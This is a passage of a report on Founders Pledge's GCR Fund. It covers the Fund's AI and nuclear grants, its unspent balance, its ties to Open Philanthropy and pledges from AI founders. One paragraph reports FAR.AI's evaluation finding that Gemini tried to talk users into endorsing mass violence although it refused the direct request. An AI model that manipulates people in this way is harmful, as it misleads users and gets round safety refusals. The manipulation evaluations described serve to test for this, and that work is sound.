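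In December, the GCR Fund paid $156,770, through active grantmaking, for a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan US think tank. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* notes that much more work had gone into keeping misaligned AI from being released than into limiting the damage if it were released. Governments were poor at spotting dangerous capabilities as they emerged, had few plans for an incident and were not ready to contain one.

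CNAS would study possible remedies, such as stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a safety review board to examine early warning incidents, and crisis procedures adapted from other fields. This work is closer to what Barnes meant by resilience than most of CLTR's is. Founders Pledge chose CNAS for its reputation, its access to senior officials and the number of former staff who had gone on to senior national security jobs. It had already funded the think tank's work on the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Founders Pledge didn't estimate the project's cost-effectiveness, but argued that the work could still shape the debate even if the government didn't adopt every proposal at once. In November 2025 CNAS published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report on managing AI risks. Its subject is close to the grant's, but that alone doesn't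 show that the grant paid for it.

As of June 2026, Founders Pledge still listed all of these recommendations as active, along with the two older ones for CHAI and CSET.

### Three grants of 2024

The larger grants that Founders Pledge highlighted for 2024 followed Ruhl's interest in relations between states more than Barnes's list.

The US National Academy of Sciences received $429,000 for a Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, which covers AI among other risks. Founders Pledge had heard from current and former policymakers that nobody had an overview of the unofficial talks between the United States, Russia and China. Some talks duplicated each other, while other topics went undiscussed. Founders Pledge and the academy therefore designed the Conclave as a twice-yearly meeting where the people involved in these talks could share information.

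The Carnegie Endowment's project was directly about AI. In November 2024 a report to Congress had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before anyone else. Founders Pledge feared that a race between the United States and China would push safety aside, and in December it began developing a project with Carnegie. A group of donors and the GCR Fund together provided $300,000. Carnegie would advise AI labs and officials and host unofficial talks on extreme risks from frontier AI. It would also look for ways to build safety into any large partnership between the government and AI companies, which might happen whether or not safety groups wanted it.

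Global Shield, a new international advocacy organisation, received $550,000 from six Founders Pledge members and the Fund to cover an urgent gap. It works on catastrophic risk in general. In September 2024 it held a summit on carrying out a US law that requires the government to assess and plan for global catastrophes. Founders Pledge also says Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of plans for keeping the government running in a disaster. Those plans would be equally useful in an AI catastrophe, a pandemic or a nuclear attack.

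The three grants total $1,279,000, of which only Carnegie's $300,000 was specifically for AI. Members and other donors paid part of the total, so the Fund itself spent less.

### Payments in tax filings

Founders Pledge Inc, the American branch, must report its grants to the tax authorities, and several websites republish the lists. ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* shows that the branch ran a donor-advised fund in 2024. Donors can use such a fund to support charities that the researchers have never examined, so the lists are not a reliable record of what Lerner's team recommends. The branch received $142.8 million in contributions that year and had expenses of $34.6 million, so donors had presumably not yet decided where much of the money should go.

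Money can also pass through Founders Pledge after someone else has chosen the recipient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, above all Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the second half of 2024, twelve people, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, assessed applications on his behalf, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The round allotted CLTR about $1.08 million from Tallinn, with Founders Pledge as the "receiving charity", the legal entity that accepts a donation and passes it on. Tallinn may have needed an American charity because CLTR is British. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) gives Founders Pledge, Inc. the same role for up to $370,000 more, presumably also for CLTR.

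Founders Pledge does recommend CLTR, but the payment doesn't prove that, because Tallinn decided to make it. The payment was also more than ten times the $100,000 that Founders Pledge itself chose to give CLTR in 2026.

The same inference is wrong for other organisations. Kindora, a website that republishes grant data, lists payments from Founders Pledge Inc to the Center for AI Safety, the Safe AI Forum and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. None of them is among Founders Pledge's AI recommendations. Each payment matches, to the dollar, the new money allotted to that organisation in Tallinn's 2024 round, so he probably paid them through Founders Pledge as well.

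## 2025 and 2026: AI takes a larger share of the Fund

The GCR Fund and the wider GCR Program changed leaders at least twice between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Ruhl, who had launched the Fund, joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team in June 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl*. But Founders Pledge describes him as a co-lead of the Fund for 2025 and part of 2026. If both are right, he kept some responsibility for the Fund at least six months after starting his new job.

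Libbie Prescott became lead of the GCR Program. According to Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, she has a doctorate in molecular biology and had worked as a US diplomat, taught at Georgetown University and directed a programme at the US National Academies. The announcement is undated, but it describes a nuclear grant the Fund made in May 2025 as recent, so she probably arrived in mid-2025 or later. Looking back on 2025, she told donors that defusing competition between great powers mattered more than ever.

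By July 2026, Founders Pledge listed Lerner as program lead and no longer listed Prescott. The rest of the team was Sammy Martin, the senior researcher, and Eli Sepulveda, a research assistant. Unlike the nuclear strategy specialist who had started the Fund, Martin specialized in AI. He had joined in 2025 from the Transformative Futures Institute, where he worked on forecasting catastrophic risks from AI.

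It is unclear whether Prescott or Lerner was in charge when Founders Pledge chose the AI grants of early 2026, which Martin wrote up.

### Ten grants in 2025

The Fund made ten grants in 2025, worth $1.68 million. Founders Pledge groups them by method, but the table below sorts them by subject.

| Recipient | Amount | Main subject | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $250,000 | AI | Talks on AI governance between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
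| INHR | $200,000 | AI | US-Chinese talks on advanced AI and on AI combined with biology |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | AI | A US government placement in AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | AI | Planning for US-Chinese talks on AGI and superintelligence |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | AI | About 14 news stories and one journalism fellow's salary for a year |
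| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | AI | Teaching arms control specialists about advanced AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | AI | Roundtables and briefings for US officials, linked to US-Chinese talks on AI |
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Nuclear | Research on how to end a nuclear war |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Nuclear | Talks between US, Chinese and Russian experts |
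| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Nuclear | Backchannel talks between nuclear experts from rival states |

On this sorting, which is not Founders Pledge's own, seven projects centred on AI received about $990,000, or 59% of the money, and three nuclear projects received $690,000. The categories overlap, since INHR and the Institute for Progress deal with biology as much as AI, and the research on ending a nuclear war also covers how AI agents might affect negotiations. The fund is also small enough for one grant to change the shares substantially. Without the $400,000 for the nuclear war research, AI's share would have been 77%.

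The Fund's grants had changed more in subject than in method. Of the $990,000 for AI, $640,000 paid for international talks or for briefing officials on them, the approach Ruhl had built the Fund around. The rest went to journalism, training and the government placement. None of the $990,000 paid for technical research on making AI systems safe.

Adding the two nuclear dialogues brings the Fund's spending on diplomacy to $930,000. Founders Pledge's claim to be one of the largest funders in the field is credible, since philanthropy gives the field only a few million dollars a year.

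The CNAS grant has the clearest reasoning of the four AI diplomacy grants. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the chipmaking and chipmaking equipment that frontier AI depends on, but they had no standing forum for discussing AI's risks. An agreement to restrict advanced chips would achieve little if one of them stayed outside it. The grant to the Institute for Security and Technology was more speculative. It paid for planning, which included finding topics that would appeal to the Trump administration.

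Founders Pledge justified the Tarbell grant by arguing that journalism affects what the public thinks is possible, and therefore what politicians think is necessary. It also said the owners of major US news outlets had been interfering with editors. A donor that supports AI safety groups has an interest in how reporters cover AI, so the grant is easier to defend if Tarbell alone decides what its journalists write. Founders Pledge describes the work as editorially independent.

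The largest nuclear grant grew out of Ruhl's research on what to do after a nuclear war has begun. Founders Pledge developed the proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The smallest grant went through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Founders Pledge had founded with Longview Philanthropy and two other partners because many nuclear projects cost more than one donor can pay. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded 12 projects a total of $5.44 million. Founders Pledge was therefore involved in considerably more nuclear funding than the Fund's accounts show.

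### Tests for AI regulators

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge arranged five AI grants worth $1,164,600, more than the Fund gave to AI projects in all of 2025.

| Recipient | Total | From the GCR Fund | From the Founders Pledge community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | $301,600 | – |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
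| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) | $100,000 | $100,000 | – |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | $63,000 | – |
| **Total** | **$1,164,600** | **$964,600** | **$200,000** |

Founders Pledge says the Fund "directed" over $1 million to these projects, which is correct only if the figure includes the $200,000 from its community. Martin wrote only about AI, so the Fund may have made other grants in those months, and AI's share of its 2026 spending is unknown.

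About two-thirds of the money, $763,000, went to AI evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can or will do. Martin argued that governments were acquiring the authority to test frontier models faster than the ability to do it well. The EU's AI Office was due to gain binding enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, which would make it the first regulator of frontier AI to have them. The American and British testing bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. In June, President Trump had ordered the government to evaluate models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access.

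Martin wrote that all these bodies were small and needed outside help. They had to test for the right risks, get results they could compare between models, and learn from earlier rounds of testing. Otherwise, the new legal powers would produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance".

FAR.AI and Apart Research both received money to test whether AI models manipulate people. FAR.AI, which Founders Pledge had recommended since before its 2024 report, had already built a test called the Attempt to Persuade Eval. Using this test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

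This is much better evidence than Founders Pledge offered for FAR.AI in 2024, when it said the group had influenced major labs but didn't name any. It now names a company, a fault and a measured change. But the change was measured only on the topics FAR.AI tested, and a developer can fix those without making a model less manipulative in general. The test also measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds.

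FAR.AI would use the new grant to develop tests for a consortium that works on manipulation for the AI Office. Apart was running a six-month task force on the same subject, and its grant paid for a team to produce metrics that the Office would need. Both nonprofits needed the money before the August deadline. Martin wrote before that date, so he could not report whether the tests were ready in time or whether the Office used them. An enforcement decision that relied on one of the tests would be the best sign that the grants had worked.

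It's less obvious that manipulation deserved $700,000 of the $763,000. Martin began with more immediate dangers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then the most advanced model, could break into computer networks on its own, and he expected models that could help build biological weapons within a few years. He chose manipulation because others were neglecting it. Google was the only major lab whose published safety framework tracked it as a formal capability, and the AI Office had a legal mandate to deal with it but not enough capacity.

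That is a reasonable case for a small donor, since a few hundred thousand dollars matters more in a field with few funders. But Martin thought the most serious danger from manipulation would come later, when people rely on much more intelligent systems to make decisions. The grants look best if regulators keep using and improving the tests until then.

The 400-member EvalEval Coalition works on a more general problem. The same model can get different scores on the same test because testers don't record the conditions, and the results are scattered among research papers, leaderboards and company documents. The coalition designed a standard format for recording results, which CAISI, a government body, has adopted. The $63,000 grant, the smallest of the five, paid for Eval Cards, a public dashboard where officials and researchers can compare results.

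### Keeping the institutions alive

The other $401,600 went toward what Martin called durability. A regulator with excellent tests can still lose its funding or political support, and safety groups can waste effort duplicating one another's work.

CLTR, the British think tank that Founders Pledge had recommended in 2023, received $100,000 to defend the UK's AI Security Institute through opinion polls, press work and shared messaging with other groups. Martin thought political support for the institute had weakened, and he argued that rebuilding it later would cost far more than protecting it now. CLTR's newsroom had already placed stories in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* and on BBC Radio.

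Founders Pledge had earlier recommended CLTR for its work as a trusted adviser to officials, whereas this grant paid for public pressure on the government. The two kinds of work can support each other, because ministers listen more closely to an adviser whose views are popular. But officials may be less willing to talk to a think tank that campaigns against the government's plans, a risk Martin did not discuss.

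Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, runs coordination groups for about 130 organisations that work on AI policy and biosecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos, dozens of organisations each had to follow the news, decide whether to respond and draft a response. Martin said this led to duplicated effort, missed opportunities and contradictory public messages. The $301,600 was meant to help the organisations respond together to the next major release.

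This is about $2,300 for each organisation, which is cheap if it saves each of them a week or two of staff time. Two other organisations had handed their coordination groups to Future Matters because they could not keep them going, so there was evidently some demand. Martin gave no example of a decision that coordination had improved. Coordination could also make mistakes more harmful, because 130 organisations that share a strategy may all be wrong at once.

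The five grants also fit the GCR Program's stated thesis less closely than the 2025 grants did. Founders Pledge still describes cooperation between great powers as a precondition for safely getting through the arrival of transformative technology. It says this thesis unifies its four portfolios (great powers and nuclear risk, AI, biosecurity, and an experimental category). Better tests in Brussels and a secure institute in London may be worth having, but they do little directly to address the rivalry between the United States and China. They are a better fit for the AI portfolio's own aims, which include evaluation and advocacy that can survive a change of government.

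### The Fund's balance

On 3 December 2025, the Fund held $7.46 million, about four and a half times what it granted that year. Founders Pledge attributed the balance to strong funding late in the year and said it would spend the vast majority of the money "in the coming quarters". It also said that crises often come without warning, so the Fund must be able to respond quickly as well as pay for long-term work.

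The Fund's totals support the first part of that explanation. By the end of 2025, it had received $10.93 million since its launch and granted $3.57 million. Subtracting the figures for 2025 leaves $2.67 million received and $1.90 million granted in earlier years. The Fund therefore began 2025 with less than $0.8 million and granted about twice that during the year. Donors gave three-quarters of the $10.93 million in 2025.

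The Fund made $964,600 in AI grants in the first half of 2026, equal to 13% of its December balance. Unless it also made much larger grants in other fields, most of the money was probably still in the Fund in June. The balance would be harder to defend if it remained unspent, because Founders Pledge says its GCR Program moves faster than the largest funders can, and donors who would rather wait already have the Patient Philanthropy Fund.

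### How independent is Founders Pledge?

Founders Pledge says it fills gaps where the largest funders' money is "too slow, too politically constrained, or too closely associated with specific actors", and calls its independence "a strategic asset". The largest of those funders, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), also helps fund Founders Pledge.

In April 2025, Founders Pledge (2025) announced $4 million from Open Philanthropy for its running costs in 2025 and 2026. Open Philanthropy lists six earlier grants worth about $11.3 million, bringing the total since 2016 to roughly $15.3 million. Open Philanthropy filed about half of that under building the field of global catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge spent $11.6 million on operations in 2025, according to its *Unlocking extraordinary impact*, so the new grant, at $2 million a year, would cover about 17% of the budget.

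None of this money goes into the GCR Fund's grants. Founders Pledge pays the cost of managing the Fund from its general budget, so it can keep its promise to donors that all of their contributions to the Fund will reach grantees. Open Philanthropy therefore indirectly helps pay for choosing the grants.

The $4 million was for general support, according to Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)* (2025), so it wasn't tied to particular causes or grantees. David Goldberg, a co-founder of Founders Pledge and then its chief executive, said that each dollar spent on operations in 2024 had led to $26 in donations, including $16 for its strongest recommendations. These are averages, and they count donations that members might have made anyway, but even a much lower figure would be a good reason to fund Founders Pledge as a way to bring new donors into the field.

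Besides the financial connections, Founders Pledge works with Coefficient Giving on biosecurity, and it relied on Open Philanthropy's research for its first AI recommendations. Ruhl moved to Open Philanthropy and, if Founders Pledge's dates are right, was still a co-lead of the Fund while he worked there.

Founders Pledge's own staff can approve a grant when a larger funder is slow or has declined, which is the kind of independence that matters most for a single grant. It can also fund groups that prefer not to take Coefficient Giving's money. Smith reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient's links to effective altruism have made it a target for people in the AI industry who think safety fears are exaggerated. A critic could still connect a Founders Pledge grantee to Coefficient in two steps.

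Founders Pledge is less convincing as a second opinion on which AI organisations are good. It shares research, staff and money with Coefficient, so a donor should not count support from both as two separate judgements. Coefficient is also much larger. Smith reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about 1,700 times the value of the five AI grants, though much of that goes to health and animal welfare.

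### Money from AI founders

In April 2026, David Silver, who used to lead reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, pledged through Founders Pledge to give away everything he makes from his shares in his new company, Ineffable Intelligence. It was the largest pledge in Founders Pledge's history and is likely to be worth several billion dollars, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). All the pledges Founders Pledge gained in 2025 totaled $1.5 billion.

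The money does not exist yet. Investors valued the company at $5.1 billion, so unless its value grows, Silver would need to own about 39% of it to make even $2 billion.

Silver's pledge ties Founders Pledge's future income to the success of a company that aims to build superintelligence, which Founders Pledge's own researchers warn about. Stricter regulation of frontier AI might reduce both the danger and the value of Silver's shares. His pledge is binding, but like any member he can ignore the researchers' recommendations, and he has not promised any of the money to AI safety.

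Other AI founders have made looser promises. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, which are worth about $99 billion, but that a filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable.

Goldberg and Allardice, the head of GiveDirectly, argued publicly for helping such donors in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026). They warned that people who grow rich from AI will put their shares into donor-advised funds, take the tax deduction and put off deciding where to give. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of their assets a year, some of it to other such funds. The law sets no minimum payout for them, whereas private foundations must distribute 5% of their assets a year. Allardice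 and Goldberg recommended independent evaluators and funds built around active grantmaking.

Founders Pledge offers both, so Goldberg was also describing his own organisation's services. Founders Pledge's overall record in 2025 supports him, since it took in $359 million and granted $297 million. The GCR Fund paid out less than a fifth of the money it had available that year, though most of that money had arrived only recently.

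Lerner does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI wealth in 2026, but that wealth could transform the program he leads. If Silver eventually gave away $2 billion and sent 1% of it to the GCR Fund, a team of three would have to find good uses for $20 million, nearly twice what all the Fund's donors had given it by the end of 2025.
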